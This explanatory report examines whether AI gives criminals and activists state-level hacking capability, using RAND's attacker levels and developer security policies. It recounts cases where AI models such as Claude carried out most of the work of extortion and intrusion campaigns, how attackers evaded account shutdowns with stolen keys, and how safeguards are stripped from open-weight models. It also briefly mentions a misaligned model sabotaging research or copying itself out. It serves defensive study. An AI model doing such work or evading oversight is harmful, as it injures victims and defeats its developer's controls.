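# Non-state groups with state-level cyber capability, and what they mean for AI threat models

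## Attackers, their capability levels and what AI security plans assume

Non-state groups are attackers that no government directs, whether criminals, political activists, companies or people working alone. State-level cyber capability is the combination of skill, staff, money, tools, time and access that until recently only government hacking programmes could assemble. Whether non-state groups now have this capability matters to developers of advanced AI because they and the researchers who advise them sort attackers into levels and choose defences for each level. Criminals are usually placed in the middle and governments at the top. If some criminals have moved to a higher level, a company that built its defences for the middle level is less protected against them than it may realise.

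A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and which attacks the defence must stop. For an AI developer, most threat models centre on the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief would also escape the developer's monitoring. Many safeguards are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove these safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version.

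Attackers can also harm a developer through data poisoning, which means adding material to training data to make the resulting model behave as they want. Through distillation, they can train another model on the outputs of the developer's model, copying some of its abilities without copying its weights. A determined group can also attack a company for months, stealing what it finds or disrupting the work.

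In 2026 Anthropic and Google reported that AI now lets criminals, activists and lone operators run campaigns that recently needed a state's resources. This gain is usually called uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. Much of the discussion concerns agentic attack frameworks, software that lets AI models carry out many steps of an intrusion with little human direction. Sceptics answer that these groups mostly exploit weak defences and that states remain well ahead. Judging between these views requires some idea of how many people and how much money "state-level" capability involves, and of what developers have assumed about it.

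### Who the attackers are

Governments hack through intelligence agencies and military units, and RAND gathered a few public figures on the scale of this work. US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive operations in 2011. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied in 2023 that China has more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea allegedly puts between $400 million and $800 million into its programme. These numbers are old or second-hand (the North Korean one is based on a 2015 news report), so they give little more than an order of magnitude.

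Governments also hire contractors to break into networks. An attack that a contractor carries out on a ministry's orders is state activity, but if the same contractor extorts a hospital for their own profit, that is crime. Outsiders often cannot tell the two apart, so whether a case counts as evidence about states or about non-state groups depends on attribution, the judgement of who was behind the attack.

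Criminal groups want money, and they carry out most intrusions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled almost four times as many intrusions by financially motivated attackers as by state-backed ones in 2024. That ratio counts only intrusions at clients who noticed something and called for help, so it probably understates the share carried out by states, whose operations tend to stay hidden. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

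Security firms call the most skilled and patient intruders advanced persistent threats, or APTs, but have mostly reserved the label for government-backed groups. *Why Biasing Advanced Persistent Threats over Cybercrime is a Security Risk*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, criticises this practice, arguing that criminals now commonly use tactics that once distinguished states. But a gang that uses a state's tactics may still lack its staff, patience or stock of secret software flaws.

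Activists want attention or to harm someone they oppose. Companies want a rival's secrets, and if the rival sells access to a model, they can get some of what they want by paying for access and distilling the model. Insiders, meaning employees and contractors with legitimate access, may act out of grievance or greed, or because an outside group has bribed, threatened or planted them. The experts in RAND's study largely agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

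### What capability consists of

An operation against a well-defended company needs, first of all, skilled staff who can find flaws, write tools, move through a network undetected and recognise what is worth taking. AI is the most obvious substitute for them because it supplies labour and expertise directly.

A group with money can buy some of the remaining capabilities. But the makers of SamSam, ransomware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018, according to RAND, by exploiting flaws that researchers had identified between 2010 and 2012. The owners of the affected machines still had not installed the fixes years later. A criminal group can therefore be rich without being especially advanced, and often has no commercial reason to become more advanced.

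A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. RAND's illustrative price for one that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser is $500,000. That is a large expense for a criminal group, and using the flaw risks exposing it. A state with a stock of zero-days has already paid for them and can use one in several operations, so each additional attack costs it much less than the purchase price. RAND therefore warned against estimating a state's capability from the cost of building an attack from scratch.

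An established attacker already has infrastructure before an operation begins, including servers, tools and footholds in other people's networks. A government agency with a budget can also fund an operation that produces nothing for two years, which is harder for a gang that needs income.

An attacker may recruit an employee, or get a candidate hired, to gain access that software cannot provide. A related method is the supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through a supplier, contractor or software component that it trusts. The difficulty varies greatly with the kind of supplier. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up about protecting research ideas, reports that experts thought attacks through open-source software were feasible for attackers at every capability level. The same experts thought tampering with hardware was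 much harder for weak attackers, because it requires physical access or relationships with manufacturers.

Intelligence officers also have legal protection, since they work with their government's permission and usually from a country that will not extradite them. Some can intercept communications through the national network. A gang may find a country that tolerates it, but even with better software it cannot order a telephone company to hand over traffic.

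### RAND's five levels

RAND combined all these parts into one scale of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching scale of security levels, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level is meant to stop attackers at the OC level with the same number. Sella Nevo and five co-authors built both scales for the 2024 report from published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, including six national-security officials and eight senior security staff at leading AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the definitions unchanged in 2026. The table summarizes them.

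| Level | People | Time and budget for the operation | Starting position | Example attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days; up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | Many hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking wholly at random | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks; up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Many individual professionals; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority work | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
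| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months; up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for insiders, considerable access | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | One year; up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover and interception | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard operations of this kind |
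| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years; up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus state resources | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these |

If "several months" means six, a crime syndicate's operation (OC3) takes about five person-years and an ordinary state operation (OC4) takes a hundred, a twentyfold gap in labour and a tenfold gap in money. An OC5 operation lasting three years would take some 3,000 person-years. On these figures, an AI system that did the work of ninety competent specialists would bring a ten-person gang up to OC4's headcount. The gang would still lack legal cover, interception capabilities and probably spies, all of which RAND's definition of OC4 also includes.

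RAND's researchers treat the levels as thresholds along a continuum, and they say that each level's title is only an intuitive example, which the definition overrides. The scale sorts operations, so one organisation can appear at several levels. A skilled hacking group counts as OC2 when it attacks at random, and an intelligence agency presumably ranks a level or two lower when it runs a less demanding operation. OC3 includes both a ten-person syndicate and a single resentful researcher because RAND judged that stopping either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. The published examples do not include activists at any level.

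Moving criminals up one level in a threat model is expensive for a company because the security measures it needs change sharply from one level of RAND's scale to the next. At SL1 it can largely rely on commercial products and its cloud provider. SL2 requires it to apply ordinary security measures thoroughly, though RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model at this level. At SL3 the company reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights and surrounds the weights with two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, with critical protections in hardware, because the defender can no longer trust general-purpose machines at the most important points. SL5 requires eight layers, and the company must keep weights that are not in production use on a network isolated from the outside world. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing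 so would probably require help from national-security agencies.

To connect attackers with defences, RAND's researchers listed 38 routes by which an attacker might reach the weights, in nine categories. Seven involve physical access and five involve recruiting or pressuring people, rather than hacking in the usual sense. With experts' help, they scored each route from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation at each capability level was to succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 protections. An operation counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. Where a level covers several sorts of attacker, the score is for whichever sort is best at that route.

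Eight of the 38 routes scored 1, meaning likely infeasible, for all attackers from OC1 to OC3, and higher than 1 for OC4 or OC5. The researchers generally placed each countermeasure in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. A company can therefore meet the whole SL3 benchmark without any measure chosen against those eight routes. If a non-state group became able to use one of them, the company would have only its general precautions against it.

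The researchers describe the scores as a conceptual centre of mass of expert opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3) than about the stronger ones, which supports RAND's 2024 assessment of criminals. But each score applies to a single attempt, and criminals make a great many. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises when many operations of the same type take place. The scores also describe what was feasible at the time, and RAND expected that some might change substantially.

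### Whom developers plan to keep out

Developers' safety policies often set their levels by naming attackers. RAND observed this in 2024 about the voluntary frameworks existing at the time, citing Anthropic's policy and the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It added that the companies had not yet worked out concrete security plans to go with the frameworks.

In an earlier edition of its policy, which has since changed substantially, Anthropic tested its ASL-3 Security Standard (the third of its "AI Safety Levels") by asking whether a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". Until May 2025 the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic then narrowed it to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic,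 2026). Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk in question came from many people gaining access to a model without safeguards, and that a method for defeating the safeguards would lead to this more readily than theft would. It also thought that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not much affect the risk. Both the standard and the amendment treat non-state outsiders as a manageable class of attacker.

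The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It sets out thresholds of AI capability and, for each, what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the lowest weapons threshold, where a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, a developer should show that "individual users and relatively small teams" will not become significantly more dangerous by using the model or stealing it. For security, Anthropic mentions precautions against opportunistic theft.

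At the next threshold, the model could substitute for the rare experts needed to design new weapons. Anthropic describes the attacker here as a "well-resourced team", such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. It does not say whether such a team works for a government. Anthropic says a developer would likely need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 to keep such a team from getting the weights. Millions of dollars is more than RAND assumes for an OC3 operation, but the comparison is loose because the money in Anthropic's example pays for building a weapon, not for breaking into an AI company.

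Anthropic first mentions states explicitly at the threshold for automated research, where AI could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top scientists. At that threshold, the developer should be able to argue that neither its products nor stolen weights would make anyone much more likely to cause a catastrophe, even a team backed by a leading state. Anthropic also wants the developer to guard against its own insiders, including the chief executive. It again expects this to require about SL4 security. But by RAND's definitions, SL4 stops most standard state operations, while stopping top-priority ones requires SL5. An AI system that could automate research is the kind of target for which a government might mount a top-priority operation, so there seems to be a gap between the attacker Anthropic names and the security it suggests.

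These are recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Its own plan at the research threshold includes "moonshot" projects aimed at unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It had launched those projects by April 2026, but launching research does not mean the defences are in place.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) instead requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its measures should stop (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. The requirement doesn't mention states, but they can count as "other expected threat actors" if the signatory expects them. Each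 signatory must describe its goal, and how its measures meet it, in a report to the EU's AI Office. The Code cites RAND's 2024 report as an example of guidance to measure against. But it attaches no budget, headcount or OC level to a "non-state external threat", so two signatories could use the term for attackers with very different capabilities.

The Code has other limits. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act; the European Commission released it on 10 July 2025. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anybody can download. The requirements on insiders are more specific. ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists four: background checks on people who might access unreleased weights, training in spotting insider threats, isolated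 environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out, and checks of training data for tampering. The last covers data poisoning, which is therefore classed as an insider threat.

The most demanding plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026. It names the top-priority operations of "the world's most cyber-capable institutions" as primary adversaries and repeats RAND's OC5 figures of 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. It plans mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, which the task force believes gives states strong reasons to steal the technology or to stop a rival from having it. The listed contributors include security chiefs or their deputies at OpenAI and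 Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, though the draft notes that being listed does not mean endorsing the whole text.

Besides model weights, the draft covers the protection of the data that goes into a model, which attackers might poison, and the model's outputs, which they might use to distil a copy. It also treats a misaligned AI model, one that sabotages research or tries to copy itself to outside systems, as a kind of insider. The draft describes detecting harmful material in training data as an open research problem, and the best available defences against poisoning as insufficient to stop sophisticated attackers.

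### Do these plans assume that only states can do the worst?

Critics of AI security planning sometimes state the assumption in a strong form, that only states can mount the worst attacks. A weaker form is that non-state groups currently operate at OC3 or below. The two claims require different evidence, and the documents disagree about them.

RAND comes closest to the strong form. Its researchers write in their explanation of SL4 that state actors have "extensive capabilities unavailable to other actors", and they define both OC4 and OC5 partly by access to state resources. Thiergart and colleagues follow RAND when they describe an adversary with state-level infrastructure and decades of accumulated access. For these top levels the strong form is close to true by definition, so no discovery about the skill of criminals could refute it. Such a discovery could instead reveal an attacker who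 does not fit the scale, such as a group with OC4's expertise and working capacity but no legal cover and no power to intercept communications. A company that reads only the titles in the table would miss that RAND's wording leaves some room for such a group. RAND places an operation by whether it is "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the description, and invites readers to pick the level that fits best and adjust.

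A company can plan for OC5 without believing that criminals are harmless, because RAND's levels are cumulative and most defences that hold against a thousand experts should hold against ten. The harm comes when a company goes no further than SL3 because it assumes that level is enough against any non-state attacker.

The weak form is an empirical claim, and it is the one that events since 2024 could overturn. RAND makes this claim by placing world-renowned criminal groups, terrorists and industrial spies at OC3. Anthropic built its old ASL-3 test around something similar. Its current policy does not depend on the claim in the same way, because at the middle threshold it describes attackers by money and training, not by employer. Signing the EU Code does not commit a company to either form. Signatories must plan for non-state attackers, but each company judges how capable those attackers are.

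Even the strong form holds only for some assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. They counted 44 attack routes, and their experts rated several as feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. Those routes include exposed credentials (such as passwords or API keys), misconfigured systems and former employees. They work mainly because the defender has made a mistake. The loss could still be severe, as the researchers think stolen insights could save an adversary years of work. An insight can also leak in a conversation, whereas the weights of a leading model run to terabytes.

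There is little to test the assumption against for the remaining kinds of attack. RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It leaves out training data poisoning and the protection of a model's integrity and availability, so its scores do not show which level of attacker could corrupt a model or keep a company under attack for months. Thiergart and colleagues include poisoning and sabotage, but they assume the same OC5 adversary for every attack and do not assess what a weaker one could do. Neither document contains a rating that supports the claim that only a state could poison a leading model, or the claim that a gang could do it easily.

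## The view that AI has given small groups state-level capability

Anthropic and Google both report that AI lets small groups do far more, but Anthropic also argues that the skill gap between states and everyone else has closed. Its argument developed from a case it published in August 2025.

### A one-person extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's AI coding tool, to steal organisations' data and demand money to keep it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though some were higher, according to the report's summary.

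Besides writing code, Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped the criminal move through the networks behind them and picked out data worth copying. It then analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note tailored to each victim. The criminal had given it a file containing preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing, but left many tactical and strategic decisions to Claude.

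Anthropic concluded that one operator could now have the impact of "an entire cybercriminal team". OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, telling The Verge that a single person could do what might otherwise have taken a team of sophisticated attackers. Both comparisons were with teams of hackers, not governments. In RAND's terms, someone who would have counted as OC2 was getting results more like those of an OC3 syndicate. A company with SL3 defences would have had to change little in its plans beyond expecting more attackers at the OC3 level.

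### The reports of September 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 10 September 2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that this method has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. It argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals, so that they now differ mainly in their goals.

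Anthropic writes that, for investigators, "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Otto explains in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) that researchers had for decades assumed that sophisticated operations came from states and crude ones from amateurs or petty criminals.

That signal fails if some criminals run operations that look like a state's ordinary ones, even if the state keeps better methods in reserve. But Anthropic also makes a stronger claim, that non-state attackers now have "access to the same capabilities previously only accessible to state actors". Better methods held in reserve would count against this claim, and the UK's national cyber agency disagrees with it.

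Two days before Anthropic's report came out, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published the September edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*. In the edition's most widely reported case, a suspected financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker then assembled a set of AI agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical faults without an operator. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* identifies the attacker as TeamPCP, a group that has been compromising open-source software since March 2026.

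SecurityWeek's headline makes Google's position sound very close to Anthropic's. In the article, SecurityWeek writes in its own words that AI lets attackers work at a scale more typical of larger and better-resourced groups, such as those affiliated with states. The passage it quotes from Google's researchers describes how quickly the attacker planned and carried out the campaign. Google's case is therefore good evidence about speed and scale, but weaker evidence that criminals can do everything a state can.

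ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* cites John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, as saying it was now safe to assume that all attackers, governments included, use AI in some way and have benefited from it. *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026) likewise reports that both state-linked and criminal groups have built AI into their attacks. If states benefit too, AI narrows the gap between them and small groups only if small groups gain more, so supporters of the view need a reason to think that they do.

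### Why small groups would gain more than states

The reason is that small groups were short of labour, which is what AI provides. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A campaign of the kind that states run against many organisations used to need many specialists.
2. AI models can now do much of the specialists' work.
3. Anyone can download an agentic attack framework that organises this work.
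4. A small group can therefore run a campaign against many victims that recently needed a state's resources.

Anthropic identifies two old limits on attackers: the supply of working exploits (programs that use a software flaw) and the supply of people skilled enough to use them. Well-resourced operations stood apart because they had the labour for reconnaissance, exploitation, building tools and processing what they stole. An agency that already has the 100 people of an OC4 operation can use AI to make them faster, while a person working alone can use it to help with work they previously had no one to do.

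AI also supplies knowledge of the target's systems. Every company's network is different, and an intruder used to need some familiarity with its systems. Anthropic reports that operators now give the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data from a group of targets, and let it examine the systems, write the programs it needs and keep trying until it succeeds. Very often the operator may not understand the systems at all. Companies with unusual or obscure systems have therefore lost some of the protection they had because intruders found those systems hard to understand.

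Anthropic considers AI's help across a whole intrusion a greater risk than the mass production of exploits, which is the main worry of many commentators. But there is evidence that exploits are becoming easier to make too. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports the company's first sighting of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, but early discovery may have prevented this, according to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. Anthropic describes a group, including two Chinese undergraduates, that used AI to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though it classes the group's work as espionage.

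The frameworks do much of what a manager would do. Typically a lead agent divides the job among other agents, which work in parallel. Some agents check the others' findings, and the software records targets and progress so that work can resume later. Anthropic names PentAGI, a public framework that reproduces much of the structure behind the suspected state campaign of November 2025. Several of the operations in its September report ran on public frameworks or adapted versions of them.

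Google has since given similar warnings. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), from 30 October, offers advice on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks. These are penetration-testing tools, which companies use to attack their own systems and find weaknesses before real attackers do. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes attackers increasingly moving from basic prompts to autonomous teams of agents. Its companion post is Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

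Attackers still need access to a capable model, and many steal that access. One way is to steal an API key, a secret code that lets software use an online service on its owner's account. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell the key, use computing power at the owner's expense, and hide their activity, because it appears to come from the owner. Google found that underground prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, which suggests that demand is rising.

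Anthropic reasons that AI makes more victims profitable to attack, because it lowers the cost of a campaign while leaving the potential payoff about the same. This is a good explanation for campaigns with many victims, each of whom gets little attention. It is less useful for judging whether a small group could spend a year on one well-defended company, which is the attack that AI developers fear most.

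### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic disrupted several clusters of activity by people it suspects are affiliates. The suspected affiliates used their own tools and seemed to work separately, but their methods and aims were similar enough that Anthropic treated them as parts of one operation.

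One affiliate appeared to specialise in supply-chain attacks. It broke into a company that provides software over the internet and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the company's customers. In about 34 hours, it also collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 corporate tenants, which are organisations' separate areas within a shared cloud service. A system issues an access token when somebody signs in, and a thief can often use it to get in without the password. According to Anthropic, "AI agents performed nearly all of the work".

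Anthropic describes the tokens as the contents of a session store, where a service keeps the passes of people who have signed in, so the attacker probably did not break into 40 companies one by one. The figure of 40 tenants may instead reflect how many companies depended on the same supplier. Supply-chain attacks generally work this way, and did before AI. AI seems to have added the ability to find and extract so much in a day and a half with very little human work.

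In another breach, an affiliate used one token stolen from a developer to gain full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In the breach of a business software company, bulk data theft followed first access within hours. A security team that needed a working day to investigate an alert would have been too late to stop either breach.

The attackers took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. At an airline, they gained access to systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. In a separate attack on a software supplier, an affiliate used Claude to help extract data from thousands of the supplier's customers. The affiliates also stole AI keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including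 a French retail chain.

Yet they made mistakes that an intelligence service would try hard to avoid. One French-speaking operator ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys that developers had left inside. The same person exposed the address of one of their own servers and several of their own credentials, and sold stolen card records through a site whose name imitated that of the French national police. This carelessness supports Anthropic's argument in one way, since it suggests that the results did not come from exceptional skill. But state-level capability also includes staying hidden, which AI did not enable these operators to do.

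### The lone activist

The contrast between a group's size and its results is sharpest in a campaign that Anthropic attributes to one person. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14.

The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The activist built a program to search for keys that their owners had accidentally exposed, then rotated among the working ones so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Anthropic normally closes an attacker's account, which is harder to do when the account belongs to a legitimate customer.

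The attacks required several kinds of expertise. With Claude's help, the activist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software, that worked on at least four victims' sites. The activist also used a weakness in a platform for managing political campaigns to obtain about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. At a media outlet, the activist planted code that profiled the browsers of thousands of visitors while searching for the editorial staff's accounts. The activist also tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would have brought the infection back.

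In all, the activist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members. The activist then combined this material with data from earlier breaches in a purpose-built search engine, which held tens of millions of entries, some with national health identifiers. The activist published it on the dark web so that anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. Building such a system would ordinarily take a team of software engineers.

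The activist matches RAND's OC2 category in staff and time, and other people were paying for the AI. But fourteen intrusions, a new exploit and a custom system for processing stolen data look more like the work of a team. Anthropic argues that AI is turning low-level "hacktivists" into advanced persistent threats, the usual label for state-backed groups. If so, a threat model that ranks attackers by headcount and budget will rank some of them too low, unless it counts their AI agents as staff.

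It is unclear how well the activist would have done against harder targets. Political parties and think tanks probably have weaker defences than a company following RAND's SL3, yet up to two-thirds of the targets may have kept the activist out. Anthropic also could not observe the same person working without AI, so its estimate of the uplift is its investigators' judgement.

### Why blocking misuse may not stop the spread

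Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in its report. It could do so because people use Claude through services that the company can monitor and cut off. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. People who hold this view therefore expect today's capabilities to reach more attackers even if Anthropic, Google and their competitors become very good at stopping misuse of their own products.

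Estimates put open-weight models around half a year behind the best closed models. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) compared models on an index of cyber abilities from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The gap in overall ability may be shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at four months on average, based on an analysis in May.

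Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count the six to seven months back from late October, which puts the matching closed models in late March or April 2026, around the time of the lone activist's campaign. If the scores carry over to real attacks, someone repeating that campaign in the autumn could have used a downloaded model at least roughly as capable, and Anthropic could not have observed the activity or closed an account to stop it.

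The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gets similar results. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* found that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, was tested on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks). It did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which dates from June. Neither model completed the hardest range.

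Anthropic's Mythos models come with safeguards that greatly limit how much they help attackers. An attacker who downloads a model of similar ability can remove its safeguards, and AISI points out that the developer cannot recall it. Some open-weight models have few effective safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

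Open-weight models can already do work that used to be expensive. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, which is within the budget of an OC1 amateur. RAND's illustrative figure for a Chrome zero-day is $500,000, but the two are not equivalent, since a flaw with a published fix is easier to find and stops being useful once users update.

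Some governments seem to accept that AI's offensive cyber abilities will keep spreading. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict these abilities to well-meaning users, and agrees with them.

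The largest models need expensive computers to run, even when their weights are free. Attackers can sometimes steal access to these computers. The National CIO Review describes an intruder who used a leaked token to set up AI services and powerful computers inside a victim's cloud account.

### What the view does not claim

Anthropic says its cases "aren’t typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. The cases show what some attackers have managed to do, but not how many others tried and failed. Anthropic does not say that most criminals now operate like states. It advises defenders to assume that any motivated attacker can get the capabilities it describes, but this is a planning assumption, not an estimate of how many attackers have them.

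The attackers in the cyber cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. This could mean the safeguards on Fable and Mythos worked, or that attackers had little need for those models. Either way, the campaigns do not show what a small group could do with the strongest AI available.

The attacks were of familiar kinds, involving stolen credentials, phishing and unpatched devices. Although the activist used a new WordPress exploit, Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. Its argument is about the resources attacks require, so it would hold even if AI never invented a new kind of attack.

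People also kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because in several of the most serious compromises a human directed every step. So the view requires only that AI do enough of the work for a few people to direct a whole campaign.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these groups broke into its systems. The stolen keys came from its customers, and an attacker who targeted about thirty AI companies looking for an unreleased Claude model never obtained it.

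## The view that states remain well ahead

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the spy agency GCHQ, agrees with Anthropic and Google that AI is helping attackers but differs on how. It says attackers have become faster, cheaper and more persistent but still exploit the same weaknesses. If so, AI has made ordinary attacks more common without giving criminals what makes the best state operations hard to stop, and developers would be right to treat states as a separate category in their threat models.

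### What the NCSC has seen and what it expects

In a blog post of 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its explanation that attack frameworks are widely available and attackers can combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. But "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and the AI agents run tools whose capabilities a typical attacker could already get.

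The same post does credit the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", but the uplift it describes lets an attacker get far more done with familiar methods. Compared with a human attacker, a framework works faster, searches more exhaustively, learns at once from its failures and costs little to run against many targets.

The NCSC also calls the frameworks noisy, meaning their activity is easy to detect. This matters a great deal for an intruder who wants to stay inside a company for a year, but less for one who needs three hours to copy a database, because an alarm helps only if somebody responds in time.

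The NCSC's forecasts use a probability scale shared by British intelligence analysts, on which "likely" means 55 to 75%, "highly likely" 80 to 90% and "almost certain" 95% or more. The table below includes judgements from that assessment, which covered the period to 2025, and from the NCSC's later one, which covers the period to 2027. The other judgements come from *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the agency's annual review, and from two news items about the review and the speeches of its chief executive, Richard Horne. These are The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) and RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

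| NCSC judgement | Period | Term used | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more sophisticated uses of AI stay restricted to well-resourced attackers | To 2025 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| AI tools make attackers better at exploiting known flaws | To 2027 | Almost certain | 95–100% |
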